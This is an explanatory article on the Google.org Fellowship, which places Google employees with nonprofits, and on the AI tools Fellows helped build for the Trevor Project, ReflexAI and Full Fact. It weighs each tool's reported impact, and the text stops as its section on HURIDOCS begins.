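# The Google.org Fellowship: Google employees building AI and data tools for nonprofits

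## What is the Google.org Fellowship, and how does a project run?

Through the Google.org Fellowship, teams of Google employees leave their usual jobs for up to six months to work full-time, without charge, for a nonprofit or a public body. Google continues to pay them, as Abril (2019) reported at the launch in *Google Is Paying Employees for Six Months of Charity Work*. Google calls these employees Fellows and the organisation that hosts them the partner. Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. It grew out of a 2004 commitment by Google's founders to put employee time and about 1 percent of the company's equity and profits toward large social problems. It gives grants, donates Google products and organises free professional (pro bono) work by employees. By the end of 2024, Google.org and Google's employees had given nearly $6 billion, according to Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025).

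The Google.org Fellowship supplies nonprofits with a team of Google employees, often alongside a grant. It is the most intensive of Google's volunteering programs, which start at a single hour of advice. Lacy Caruthers, then Google.org's director for employee engagement, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Google to Donate 50,000 Hours of Pro Bono Tech Help to Charities* (2019) that nonprofits wanted to do more with technology but could not find or keep the skilled people they needed, a problem a grant alone may not solve. Google already employed such people. Jen Carter, who founded the Fellowship and heads technology at Google.org, traces the idea to the 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, which crashed. The government had money but had hired the wrong staff, she told The Product Manager podcast, and engineers from Google and other companies took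 time off to repair the site.

### From five people at Thorn to 100,000 hours a year

Google.org tried the idea in 2018 at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse and that already had a Google.org grant. Five Google employees spent six months there. Thorn held hundreds of millions of pieces of data, and the text, phone numbers and photographs in online advertisements could help identify trafficked children. The Fellows and Thorn's engineers used AI to find patterns in this data that could help police find victims and perpetrators. Samantha Ainsley, one of the five, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the team found unusually efficient code, written by people who had to make every dollar count. The team had expected to build basic infrastructure before it could start. The Fellows had experience with very large datasets, and they kept asking whether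 a solution that worked now would still work with far more data.

Google made the program official on 15 January 2019. The next team, seven software engineers and data scientists, spent three months at Goodwill Industries International, a large American job-training nonprofit that had received a $10 million Google.org grant in 2017. Goodwill's local organisations run their own programs and collect their own data, so the national office had trouble telling which kinds of training worked best. The Fellows' task was to develop a common data strategy. Google set a target of 50,000 hours of work for 2019, which it expected to be enough for five to ten projects.

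The target of 50,000 hours equals the work of about 48 six-month Fellows, since a Fellow who works 40 hours a week for 26 weeks puts in 1,040 hours. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported a plan for 40 to 60 technologists, each serving three to six months. That fits the target except at the low end, because 40 Fellows could supply only 41,600 hours even if they all stayed six months. Each project would get 5,000 to 10,000 hours. The Goodwill project was smaller, at roughly 3,600 hours.

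Google's employees were already giving this much time in total. According to Abril, more than 5,000 of them volunteered over 50,000 hours in 2018 through GoogleServe, an older community service scheme, but they spread those hours across 400 projects. That is around ten hours per person and 125 per project. Few organisations can get working software out of 125 hours, and the Fellowship's new idea was to concentrate the same effort on a handful of partners.

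The program then grew. In *How technologists & nonprofits can partner to deliver lasting impact*, a conference talk, Carter said that over 100 Google employees had completed more than 100,000 hours of full-time pro bono work in "this past year". The transcript is undated, but the Women in Tech Global Conference's listing for the talk (2021) scheduled it for 8 June 2021, so "this past year" means either 2020 or the twelve months up to that June. At 1,040 hours per Fellow, 100,000 hours is the work of about 96 Fellows, which is consistent with Carter's count of employees. Both figures are about twice the 2019 target. The listing also mentions over 250,000 hours of pro bono work under Carter's lead. That total probably includes shorter volunteering as well, since Carter ran all of Google's pro bono programs.

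Google.org's latest total for the Fellowship is more than 500,000 hours up to the end of 2024. That averages about 83,000 hours a year over the six years since the launch, equivalent to about 80 six-month Fellows a year. The doubling of the early years seems not to have continued, although the average would be higher if the total were well above 500,000.

### From selection to handover

In the 2021 talk, Carter went through the stages of a project, starting with how Google.org picks one. It scores every candidate against a rubric. The first criterion is impact on the partner's whole field, not just the partner. For example, one reason Google.org liked the idea of a disaster-mapping tool for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, was that other relief organisations could use the same open-source code.

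The next criterion is whether a team can finish something self-contained in the time it has. Google.org also asks whether the problem needs AI. Carter told The Product Manager podcast that many proposals plan to use AI where basic data analysis would get the organisation 80 or 90 percent of the way for a fraction of the effort. Google.org prefers cases where a partner has tried something simpler and seen it fail. The Trevor Project, a crisis service for LGBTQ young people, had tried ordering its waiting queue with simple rules, which didn't work.

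Some Fellowships involve no AI. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 15 Fellows helped the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, build an information service for refugees, described in *Helping to create a more resilient Europe* (Barnett and Kroeber-Riel, 2022). The team's interviews suggested that refugees needed basic information that they could get without a smartphone and with a poor connection or none. According to Carter, the service went on to match over 15,000 individuals and families with temporary housing. Carter added that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, might one day answer refugees' questions there, but the first version did not use one.

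Google.org also considers Google employees' skills and interests. It favours projects that involve machine learning, mapping, large datasets or products that depend on careful user design. Employee interest matters because Fellows apply for their places, so an unpopular project would be hard to staff.

Once it has chosen a project, Google.org narrows it, usually with a design sprint, a short workshop in which participants choose their users, define the problem and test a prototype before anyone builds the product. Carter's example is the Vera Institute of Justice, an American criminal justice organisation that wanted to make data about local jails public across the country. Before the Fellowship began, staff from Google and Vera met with policy advocates, researchers, journalists and others. The meeting opened with short talks by experts, because the Fellows knew little about jails and a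 nonprofit's staff may not know what technology can do. The group discussed about 19 kinds of possible user, then voted and kept a couple: advocates and "inside champions", presumably people within the system who wanted change.

Cutting 19 groups to a couple makes sense even with a free team of engineers, because the end date is fixed and a smaller team at the partner will have to maintain whatever the Fellows build. Every extra feature adds to that team's work. A tight scope also leaves the Fellows time for dull work that will be useful later, such as writing unit tests, which are small automatic checks that show future programmers when a change has broken something.

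A typical team has 5 to 15 Fellows, including engineers, product managers, designers, and researchers who study how people use a product. Over a full six months, the team works 5,200 to 15,600 hours. Carter compared this with one volunteer who gives a fifth of the working week for three months, which comes to about 100 hours, or a fiftieth of what a five-person team contributes.

Google.org asks partners to treat the Fellows as new employees. The Fellows learn about the problem area, attend the organisation's general meetings and have coffee with colleagues they would not otherwise meet. Carter justified this with research that linked a team's effectiveness more closely to psychological safety, the sense that one can take risks in front of colleagues, than to seniority or sitting in the same place. A group in Google's personnel department wrote a curriculum on psychological safety for Fellows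 and partners. At Thorn, where staff deal daily with evidence of child abuse, colleagues regularly checked how the others were coping. Ainsley told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that joining in meant dropping the guarded manner that she and other women in engineering often adopt at work.

In the last stage, which Google.org calls off-boarding, the Fellows hand over the code, the documentation and their knowledge to the partner and return to Google. Carter's main advice was to plan for this before the project starts. Nonprofits and governments had complained to Google.org about earlier volunteers who built something good but left nobody in charge of it. To address this, Google.org offers a grant, which the partner can use to hire a maintainer, or training for someone already on the partner's staff.

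### Who looks after the tool

Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, had raised this problem at the start. About five years before the pilot, Thorn had tried to use volunteer engineers and failed. Her worry, she told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, was that nobody would continue a volunteer's work after the volunteer had gone. She thought the pilot went better because Thorn by then resembled a software company, with engineers, data scientists and product managers making up more than half of its staff. She doubted that a nonprofit without a strong technology team would get much from a Fellowship.

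Google agreed, and Caruthers said that when it chose later partners, it would give weight to whether they had the in-house expertise to maintain a project after the Fellows left.

This makes sense for the tools but is awkward for small charities. Google.org set up the program because nonprofits cannot find or keep engineers, and then preferred nonprofits that already had them. A charity with three staff and a spreadsheet has exactly this problem but is a poor candidate. Carter's later remedies soften the rule somewhat, since a grant can pay for a maintainer, but the charity must still recruit that person and keep paying the salary when the grant runs out. Open-source code is of limited help because somebody has to install and run it.

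Nonprofit Quarterly, a publication outside Google, viewed the model more favourably. It considered the model useful for organisations that need short-term technical work but cannot afford, or do not need, permanent staff to do it, provided that the volunteers' skills closely match the need. It judged that Goodwill met this condition, though Goodwill is also one of the largest nonprofits in the United States. For other nonprofits, Google offers consultations and part-time volunteers. It also supports intermediaries such as Tech To The Rescue, a Polish organisation that matches nonprofits with technology companies willing to work for free.

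### How partners get in

In 2019 a charity could not apply for Fellows. Google was working only with organisations that already had its grants, which it increasingly awarded through open competitions.

Google.org's first large funding call for AI was the 2019 AI Impact Challenge. ITPro's *UK misinformation fighter selected as Google AI grantee* reported that it drew 2,602 applications for a shared $25 million, and that Google.org chose 20. Forty percent of the applications came from organisations with no experience of AI. Google judged applications on feasibility, potential impact, scalability and responsible use of AI, which are close to the criteria in the Fellowship's rubric. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact was among the winners and later hosted Fellows.

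In November 2022, Google.org opened an *Impact Challenge* on "Tech for Social Good", which let organisations in Europe compete directly for a Fellowship. It offered nonprofits, universities, public bodies and social enterprises up to €3 million and a team of Fellows for up to six months. It was the first Impact Challenge to promise a Fellowship as well as funding. Google.org accepts applications for support only through its Impact Challenges, according to its page *Our approach*.

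The newer route is the Generative AI Accelerator, a six-month program for organisations that want to build tools with generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. Lewin (2024), in *21 nonprofits join our first generative AI accelerator*, announced a first group of 21, which shared more than $20 million. Three of them also got full-time Fellows: Tarjimly, which translates for refugees, and Benefits Data Trust and mRelief, which help Americans claim public benefits. Carter (2025), in *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator*, reported that a second group of 20 followed in June 2025 and shared $30 million.

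The other 18 organisations in the first group received much less help, through the Accelerator. NonProfit PRO's *Google Accepting Applications for Generative AI Accelerator Program* sets out the second-year terms. Google assigns each organisation a part-time AI coach and a part-time project manager, and provides training, mentors and, for those who qualify, credits for its cloud computing service. The organisation gets at least $500,000 to spend within 30 months, and its decision-maker and technical lead each give about four hours a week to the program. Even a small Fellowship team puts in 200 hours a week and writes much of the product, whereas an Accelerator coach advises the organisation's own staff or contractors as they build it. This costs Google far less per partner. It may also weaken Cordua's objection, because the people who wrote the code are still there, or at least still under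 contract, when the coach leaves.

Accelerator applicants have to show that generative AI is integral to their project, a requirement the refugee service for Ukraine would not have met. The Fellowship's rubric instead covers whether applicants could manage without AI.

### What Google gets out of it

Google has been open about expecting something in return. Caruthers put helping grantees first, but also hoped Fellows would develop professionally and come back to build better and more inclusive products. At the launch, Google gave the example of Ainsley, an engineer who had been wondering whether to stay in the profession and returned, in her words, "a stronger and more dedicated engineer". She also brought Thorn's gentler way of dealing with colleagues back to her team.

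One enthusiastic volunteer picked by the employer is weak evidence about the rest. Carter made broader claims in a webinar, which the volunteering company Goodera summarised in *How Google Applies AI to Scale Social Impact* (2025). She said that employees who volunteer their skills gain new ones, make connections across the company and move more easily between jobs, and that even employees who don't volunteer report more pride in the company and a stronger intention to stay. The summary gives no figures, but the claims are plausible. If they are true, retaining engineers could by itself repay a good part of the cost.

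Google also gains publicity. In a case study titled *Google.org*, the Trevor Project says the joint work brought both organisations "extensive positive press coverage", in outlets including VentureBeat, Fast Company and MIT Technology Review, and won a Halo Award, a prize for corporate social programs. It adds that Google.org had wanted to show what AI could do for nonprofits. Google sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in showing this. Some projects also build on Google's commercial products, which partners may one day have to pay for, though Google does not name this among its aims.

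### The program in 2026

The Fellowship is still running. On 22 April 2026, Watch Duty (2026), a nonprofit that alerts the public to wildfires, announced that Google engineers were joining it as Fellows. Watch Duty's reporters listen live to hundreds of emergency radio streams, and a major fire in Los Angeles County alone can use more than 20 frequencies. The Fellows are to build a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to transcribe this traffic and pick out signs of new fires. People will still verify what reaches the public. Watch Duty had held a $2 million Google.org grant since 2024, so it joined the Fellowship in much the same way as Thorn and Goodwill. In August 2026, *Google.org's Global Programs* still described the Fellowship as a team working full-time for up to six months.

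The Fellowship has become less prominent. In October 2026, the funding and programs listed on Google.org's home page, *Google's philanthropy*, included the Generative AI Accelerator but not the Fellowship. (The "Google PhD Fellowship" on the same list is a separate program for doctoral students.) Google.org also no longer promises a team of Fellows in its open calls, as it did in the European call of 2022. Its form for the 2026 calls, *Google.org Impact Challenge* (2026), lists funding, a place in an Accelerator and pro bono help from employees. Google (2026) put $30 million into the call on government services in February, and Johnson (2026), in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, announced $36 million for the winners of the science call in October.

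*Tech To The Rescue × Google.org* (Camerano, 2026) introduces 15 organisations that will spend a year with volunteer teams from other technology companies, and says that some of them came through "Google.org's Skills-Based Volunteering Fellowship". It is unclear whether this is the same program as the Google.org Fellowship. It could be a loose name for it, since Carter's remit covers both skills-based volunteering and the Fellowship. It could also be a newer and lighter scheme. Camerano mentions neither full-time work nor a six-month term, and Google.org's list of its global programs has no entry under that name. At least two of the organisations, the Indian maternal health charity ARMMAN and the American benefits service One Degree, were in the Accelerator's 2025 group, which suggests that Google.org was referring organisations it already supported. A place on Tech To The Rescue's list is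 not evidence that an organisation has hosted a full-time Google team.

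## What did Fellows build for the Trevor Project, and does the training tool work?

The Trevor Project counsels LGBTQ young people by phone, text and online chat at any hour, and volunteers do much of this work. From 2019 to the end of 2020, two teams of Google.org Fellows helped the charity build three AI systems: a queue that puts people at high risk of suicide first, automatic moderation for its online forum, and a chatbot that trainee counselors practice with. The chatbot, called the Crisis Contact Simulator, is the best known. Trevor trained more than 1,000 counselors with it in 2021, but there appears to be no published test of whether it makes them better at the job.

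Trevor wanted all three because it had too few counselors, so some young people had to wait at busy times. Around 2018, Trevor could train only about 30 counselors a quarter, according to VentureBeat's *How The Trevor Project uses AI to help LGBTQ youth*. A staff member had to play a young person in crisis in every practice conversation. Office hours also suited few trainees, since nearly 70 percent of Trevor's text and chat counselors volunteered on nights and weekends.

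As a winner of the AI Impact Challenge, The Trevor Project received $1.5 million and 11 Fellows in 2019, then $1.2 million and a second team from July 2020, according to Google's *How The Trevor Project is using AI to help prevent suicide*. Sources disagree about the total number of Fellows. The Trevor Project gave it as "nearly 30" when it launched the simulator in March 2021, but its case study lists 26 Google employees, all full-time. Engage for Good's *AI For Social Impact*, in its award write-up, also gives 26, but with 21 working full-time and five working a fifth of their week. This count is the most detailed and probably the best, and it implies about 22,900 hours of work, nearly half of what Google had planned for the entire Fellowship in 2019.

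### Who waits and who goes first

The queue directly affects people in crisis. *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow* (Lee, Fichter and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Someone who contacts Trevor by text or chat answers four questions: whether they have attempted suicide before, whether they are having thoughts of suicide, how upset they are and, in their own words, what is going on. A text classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then assigns them to a standard or priority queue. Counselors take people from the priority queue first.

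The team started with ALBERT, a compact language model already trained on web text. It trained the model further on anonymised chat transcripts and posts from TrevorSpace, the charity's forum, to fit it to the way these young people write. Finally, it trained the model on past intake forms, each paired with the risk level that a counselor had recorded after talking to the person. It helped a lot to turn the yes/no answers into written questions and answers and give the model the whole form as text.

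Choosing how readily the model should flag people was harder, because flagging too few would miss some who were in danger, while flagging too many would fill the priority queue and make the people most at risk wait behind others. The team simulated the queue using past traffic and the number of counselors available, then chose the setting that gave high-risk people the shortest wait. It also compared error rates across more than 20 demographic categories to check that the model did not favour or disfavour any group more often than the old system had. Software removed names and places from the data, which stayed on Trevor's own systems, where Google could not access it.

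The model did better than a simpler one that used only the multiple-choice answers, though Lee and colleagues gave no error rates. They said the main weakness was the form itself. Two young people could give very similar answers and turn out, after a long conversation with a counselor, to be at opposite levels of risk. No model can distinguish them using those answers alone, so they suggested working on better questions.

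According to Engage for Good, waits fell by 79 percent for high-risk texters in the priority queue. A large drop is plausible because moving people to the front shortens their wait almost by definition. But the figure leaves out high-risk people whom the model wrongly put in the standard queue, and they may now wait longer. Engage for Good also credits the queue with a threefold rise in the number of high-risk people served in late 2020. That rise is much weaker evidence that the queue helped, because demand was growing quickly at the time.

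Much less is public about the forum moderation. In 2020, Google planned to flag and address unsafe content on TrevorSpace. Engage for Good describes a tool that flags posts suggesting a user is in crisis, so that Trevor can direct the user to its counselors. Neither source gives the tool's error rates, although a missed post could matter as much as a mistake in the queue.

Prioritizing a queue only changes the order in which people are answered. To answer everyone sooner, Trevor needed more counselors, and the simulator was meant to help train them.

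### How the simulator works

The Crisis Contact Simulator plays a young person in a text conversation with a trainee. The first persona, Riley, is a 16-year-old from North Carolina who feels anxious and depressed. Riley worries about coming out to family as genderqueer, has told friends who reacted badly, and has had suicidal thoughts in the past. Before the chatbot existed, Trevor's staff played this part, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI is Training Counselors to Deal with Teens in Crisis* (2021).

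Although the Fellows came from Google, the team chose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on about 8 million web pages. Taki Hasegawa, a machine learning engineer at Trevor, explained the choice in API Evangelist's interview *Taki Hasegawa, The Trevor Project*. Trevor's team tried several models and found that GPT-2 gave realistic replies of about the right length throughout a conversation. The team then trained it further on thousands of transcripts of role-plays between staff and trainees.

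Trevor has not explained in detail how it keeps Riley's story consistent. The transcripts probably help a lot, since staff had played Riley from the same background many times. In Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, Trevor described a form its staff used to rate how sensible, specific and authentic conversations were, and whether they taught what they were supposed to. Early trainees reported that the chatbot answered poorly in certain situations. Hasegawa said that such complaints became much rarer after the team revised it.

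Maggi Price, a Boston College researcher who studies care for transgender young people, found the idea promising overall but doubted how well a chatbot trained on role-plays could represent a real person (Metz, *How chatbots are being used to train crisis counselors*, CNN). Trevor did use real transcripts, with the names removed, to train its queue model, but that model only picks one of two queues. A model that writes text might repeat something a young person had said in confidence, so role-plays were the safer choice for the chatbot, though less realistic.

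In the training course, the simulator replaced the first two role-plays, and instructors still led the later ones. Trevor tells trainees that they are talking to an AI. They have to build trust and ask direct questions. Drew, a second persona, is a 21-year-old transgender man in California whose coworkers harass him, and he reveals his suicidal thoughts only if the trainee asks. Dan Fichter, Trevor's head of AI, told Metz that most trainees had probably never typed such a question before. A human trainer still reads the transcript and gives feedback, so the simulator saves staff the time they spent acting but not the time they spend reviewing.

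Trevor promises that young people who contact it will always reach a trained human counselor. Its leaders explain this mainly by saying that human connection is the core of the service. The chatbot's mistakes are another good reason. When a counselor demonstrating the tool for CNN asked Drew how it had felt to talk to his boss, Drew replied, "sorry, idk :/..". A trainee can learn from this by rephrasing the question, but a suicidal teenager who got an equally empty answer might leave.

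### What Trevor's own figures show

By December 2021, the Trevor Project had trained more than 1,000 counselors with the simulator (The Trevor Project, 2021). It had also built Drew without Google's help, which suggests that its staff had learned how the tool worked. Metz put the total number of text and chat counselors at 1,205, up from just over 700 in March. The number had grown by about 70 percent in nine months, but Trevor had aimed to triple it within the year.

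It is also unclear how much of the growth came from the simulator. VentureBeat reported in November 2020, four months before the launch, that Trevor was already training over 100 counselors a month because it had moved much of the course online. At that rate, it would have trained at least 900 people in the next nine months even without the simulator. The jump from 30 a quarter therefore came mostly from the online course. Hasegawa also called the simulator one key part of "a lot of projects". The simulator may have let Trevor keep up this pace with fewer staff, but Trevor has not published how many hours it saved.

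The number of people trained is weak evidence of their skill. Sam Dorison, a former Trevor executive, gave more relevant evidence in Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*, where he said trainers found people better prepared for the human-led role-plays after using the chatbot. However, Dorison now runs a company that sells similar software. *TIME* named the simulator one of its best inventions of 2021, but it was judging the idea rather than trainees' performance.

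In *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Bragazzi, Crapanzano and colleagues (2023) looked for research on chatbots for LGBTQ people and for the counselors who work with them. They included the simulator among seven tools but found no details of its technical development, implementation or clinical effectiveness. Some details of its development were public, since Trevor had told journalists which model it used and what it trained the model on. But they seem to have been right that no details of its effectiveness were available.

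### Experiments with similar tools

The closest controlled evidence comes from a different system. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain who had less than a year of counseling experience. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with a simulated patient, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and had another ten-minute conversation with a third. A randomly chosen half received AI feedback during the practice, which commented on their replies and suggested better ones. The others practised without feedback. Software then compared each person's counseling skills in the first and last conversations.

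Among people who only practised, empathy scores fell by 0.52 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Those who also got feedback improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had told them. Their empathy scores rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and ended 0.72 standard deviations above those of the practice-only group.

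Louie and colleagues suggest that the novices learned from how the simulated patients reacted. The patients were sceptical of advice, and both groups gave poor advice less often by the end. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, so people who had no other feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic.

This supports the design of Trevor's course, in which a human trainer comments on every simulated conversation. Dropping that step to save money would be a mistake. But the experiment cannot show that Trevor's tool works. It had no group without AI practice, it lasted 75 minutes, and it left out suicidal patients, who are the main reason for Trevor's training. The final conversation was also with a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to real people.

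Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, examined the realism that worried Price. They compared 64 text role-plays in which German students played the client with 74 in which a language model did, using the same case studies. The simulated clients used 45 percent of their sentences to explore the problem, compared with 59 percent for the students, and moved on to solutions more readily. Trainee counselors steered the conversation about half as much with the simulated clients as with the students.

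If Riley and Drew behaved like this, trainees would get too little practice in drawing out a reluctant teenager. Trevor designed both personas to hold back and trained them on conversations in which staff did so, whereas Rudolph and colleagues gave their model written instructions. Trevor's version may well be better in this respect, but nobody has compared the two. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one, fairly old model and used software to classify the sentences.

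### Does Trevor still use it?

The Trevor Project probably doesn't use the simulator much now, if at all. The last clear account of the simulator in use is Hasegawa's interview, which seems to date from 2022. In June 2026, The Trevor Project's website told prospective volunteers that they had to book role-plays in advance, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time. It did not mention a chatbot, though the simulator's main attraction had been that people could practise whenever they liked. The simulator could still be among the course's unnamed "practice activities".

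Trevor had also closed its general volunteer application. It had a very large number of applications on file and no training groups scheduled, and it gave no reason. In 2021 the charity was short of trained counselors and wanted to train people faster. Five years later it had plenty of willing people but was not training them, a problem that cheaper role-play evidently could not fix.

### From Trevor to veterans

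The idea has done better outside Trevor. Dorison and John Callery, Trevor's former vice president of technology, founded ReflexAI in 2022 after other crisis organisations asked for the technology. Google.org also supported ReflexAI with $1 million and, for six months, a team of nine full-time Fellows and eight part-time volunteers, according to Hepburn and Google's *How Veterans are using AI to practice critical conversations*. Many of the team were veterans or had veterans in the family.

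Together they built HomeTeam, a free online course that teaches veterans to support one another before a crisis. ReflexAI launched it in November 2023. It has four modules, on communicating support, talking about suicide, establishing safety and finding help. After each of the first three, users practise on Blake, a simulated 35-year-old veteran whose friend has just died. A checklist suggests what to say if they get stuck. In *Celebrating Veterans Day and reflecting on HomeTeam's anniversary*, Callery (2024) reported that the course had users in more than 40 states after a year, but did not give the number of users.

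*Leveraging AI for Clinician and Service Member Suicide Prevention Training*, by Penix-Smith, Allotey-Addo and colleagues, reports an outside study for the US Army's Walter Reed research institute. In the study, 15 military clinicians and 37 service members, many of them medics, took the course. About half agreed that the role-plays were helpful, realistic and good for their confidence, a modest result that measures their opinions rather than their skill. The criticisms fit the experiments well. 42 percent wanted more feedback on their performance, and another concern was that Blake might not show real people's reluctance to discuss suicide.

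ReflexAI also sells simulations to crisis lines. Its largest known customer is the Veterans Crisis Line. According to Mission Daybreak, a government competition in which ReflexAI won a second-place award, the line has more than 1,200 responders and began using the tools with whole groups of new trainees in May 2024. Trainees get automatic feedback after each conversation, which is what made the difference for the novices studied by Louie and colleagues. Crisis line staff rated the tools highly in pilots. Penix-Smith and colleagues called for randomized trials that compare this kind of practice with ordinary training, and the Veterans Crisis Line would be a good place to run one because it trains so many people.

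## What did Fellows build for Full Fact and HURIDOCS?

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and HURIDOCS, a Geneva nonprofit that builds databases for human rights groups, each won a grant in the AI Impact Challenge and hosted seven Fellows. Both had more text than their staff could read, so they turned to text classification, the technique behind the Trevor Project's queue. Full Fact's software finds statements that may be worth checking, and HURIDOCS's software suggests topics for human rights documents. Other organisations now use both tools. Full Fact's headline figure of "100,000 claims a day" is probably a count of sentences rather than claims, and HURIDOCS's best-known time saving comes from only one partner.

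### How a classifier learns to spot a claim

Both teams started with BERT, a language model from Google Research. BERT had already processed hundreds of millions of sentences in over 100 languages, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI to help fact check party manifestos* (2019). As at the Trevor Project, the teams then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on examples that people had labelled. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each label and developers slightly adjust its internal values to reduce its errors. This needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch. Full Fact's staff labelled nearly 5,000 sentences.

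The labels grew out of a scheme that Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, developed with Full Fact's fact-checkers. Here is how it sorts some of their example sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Can a fact-checker check it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | Quantity | Yes |
| "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility." | Correlation or causation | Yes |
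| "School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." | Prediction | Usually not in advance |
| "I can't save for a deposit." | Personal experience | No, public information cannot settle it |
| "What do you think?" | Not a claim | No |

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left importance out of the scheme because they considered it an editorial judgement. People still find the scheme hard to apply. When 80 volunteers labelled sentences from political television, their agreement across seven categories was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose only to 0.53 when the researchers merged the categories into "claim" and "not a claim". This disagreement limits how consistent a model trained on such labels can be.

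### What the Fellows added at Full Fact

Full Fact shared its three-year, $2 million grant with the Open Data Institute and the fact-checkers Africa Check and Argentina's Chequeado (Full Fact, 2019). The Fellows arrived in 2020 (Floodpage, 2021, *How fact checkers and Google.org are fighting misinformation*).

If that date is right, the Fellows did not build the original claim detector. Full Fact had one in 2018, and it used the newer BERT version on party manifestos in the December 2019 election. Full Fact's *How AI helps us detect 100,000 potential claims a day* (2021) says the Fellows mainly helped Full Fact deal with the detector's output, which was still far too long to read. They helped build a system that identifies who made each claim. It links "Johnson", "the PM" and "BoJo" to the same man, so a fact-checker can list everything a politician has claimed in the past 24 hours. Floodpage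 also credits the Fellows with helping to group claims by topic and match similar ones across newspapers, social networks and radio.

The software collects text from these sources, transcribes speech and splits everything into sentences. It then labels the sentences and compares them with claims that Full Fact has already checked. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) explains the comparison. One model measures how close two sentences are in meaning, and other components look for shared words and names. A small neural network combines these signals to estimate how likely the sentences are to make the same claim. Names matter because the software often confused different people or places when it relied on meaning alone, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025).

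An ordinary keyword search would miss many repeats of a claim. *AI tools*, an article on how Full Fact and Britain's statistics regulator use the software, gives an example from 2022, when the Highway Code changed. One newspaper wrote about cyclists "on either side of a vehicle", and another told motorists that cyclists could pass "both on the right and the left". The software recognised the two statements as the same claim.

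### 100,000 of what?

In spring 2021, Full Fact and Google announced that the software was detecting about 100,000 claims a day, 1,000 times more than Full Fact could before. Floodpage extrapolated this to more than 36.5 million claims a year. But *Bad information ruins lives* (2021), the slides for a talk Full Fact gave three weeks after its announcement, gives 100,000 as the number of *sentences* collected each day. Corney also gives 100,000 as a number of sentences. According to the slides, most sentences are not claims and only 30 percent of claims are checkable, which would leave fewer than 15,000 checkable claims a day.

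The comparison with earlier work is also uneven. *AI tools* puts Full Fact's previous capacity at around 100 claims a day, and people had probably picked out most of those themselves, whereas the later 100,000 are sentences that a program scanned. Part of the increase may also predate the Fellows, since Google's announcement gives a figure of 50,000 claims a day during "the UK election", presumably the one in 2019.

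Full Fact estimated in 2019 that its classifier was 75 to 80 percent accurate. Many of the classifier's mistakes are harmless, because a fact-checker can look into a claim about a quantity even if the software labels it a claim about a cause. Mislabeling a checkable claim as a prediction is worse, because Full Fact filters out predictions.

The 2018 detector's task was easier because it only separated claims from other sentences. About 88 percent of the sentences it flagged were claims, and it found 80 percent of the claims in the test data. Full Fact does not seem to have published accuracy figures for its current classifier or the tool that matches repeated claims.

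Even the simple counts can be unreliable. Full Fact's manifesto analysis lists 739 sentences containing claims in the Plaid Cymru manifesto, which had only 670 sentences. Full Fact may have counted some sentences once for each type of claim they contained.

### What fact-checkers do with the results

Repeated claims are better evidence that the software helps. In November 2021, Boris Johnson told Parliament that more people were in work than before the pandemic. This was true of employees on payrolls but not of all workers, because self-employment had fallen. By March 2023, the software had found 27 repeats of the claim, and Full Fact had intervened nine times, according to *AI tools*. These numbers are far smaller than 100,000, but each repeat gave Full Fact something specific to act on. According to the 2021 slides, the software normally found between zero and ten matches a day.

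The software has also influenced what other organisations check. Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking* that Full Fact's models had identified the claims behind 25 percent of Africa Check's published fact checks. Full Fact's *How we're using AI to scale up global fact checking* (2020) puts the share in Argentina at half, but it refers only to "AI tools", and Full Fact may not have built them all. Nobody knows how many of these claims the fact-checkers would have found anyway.

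Full Fact (2024) reported that 45 organisations in 26 countries used the tools in 2024. In two weeks in Ghana, the software found 12 repeats of a false claim about how many students had benefited from free secondary schooling. A group of 25 Arabic-speaking organisations has published over 200 fact checks of claims found with the tools, a useful but modest average of about eight each.

Finding more claims does not give fact-checkers more time to investigate them. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021, after the Fellows' work. Full Fact's team still chose what to check in a morning discussion, considering how widely a claim had spread, who had made it and how much harm it could do. Full Fact (2025) reported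 that in April 2025 it still had someone following the morning's political interviews and a rota for monitoring newspapers and social media. It called the search for the right claims labour-intensive even with the software.

Full Fact has since tried to automate more of the selection. Nyariki (2025) reports in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that Full Fact's software now scores how likely each claim is to be worth checking, and that generative models help estimate potential harm. Full Fact does not use the models to judge whether a claim is true, because it doesn't consider them reliable enough. Google withdrew its funding in 2025, and Full Fact now develops the tools without it.

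### Sorting recommendations at HURIDOCS

HURIDOCS's best-documented use of the technique concerns the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records. Each year the review covers 42 states and can produce up to 8,000 recommendations. The organisation UPR Info collects these in a database and sorts them by topic so that campaigners can find what a government has been asked to do. Its small team used to assign the topics by hand.

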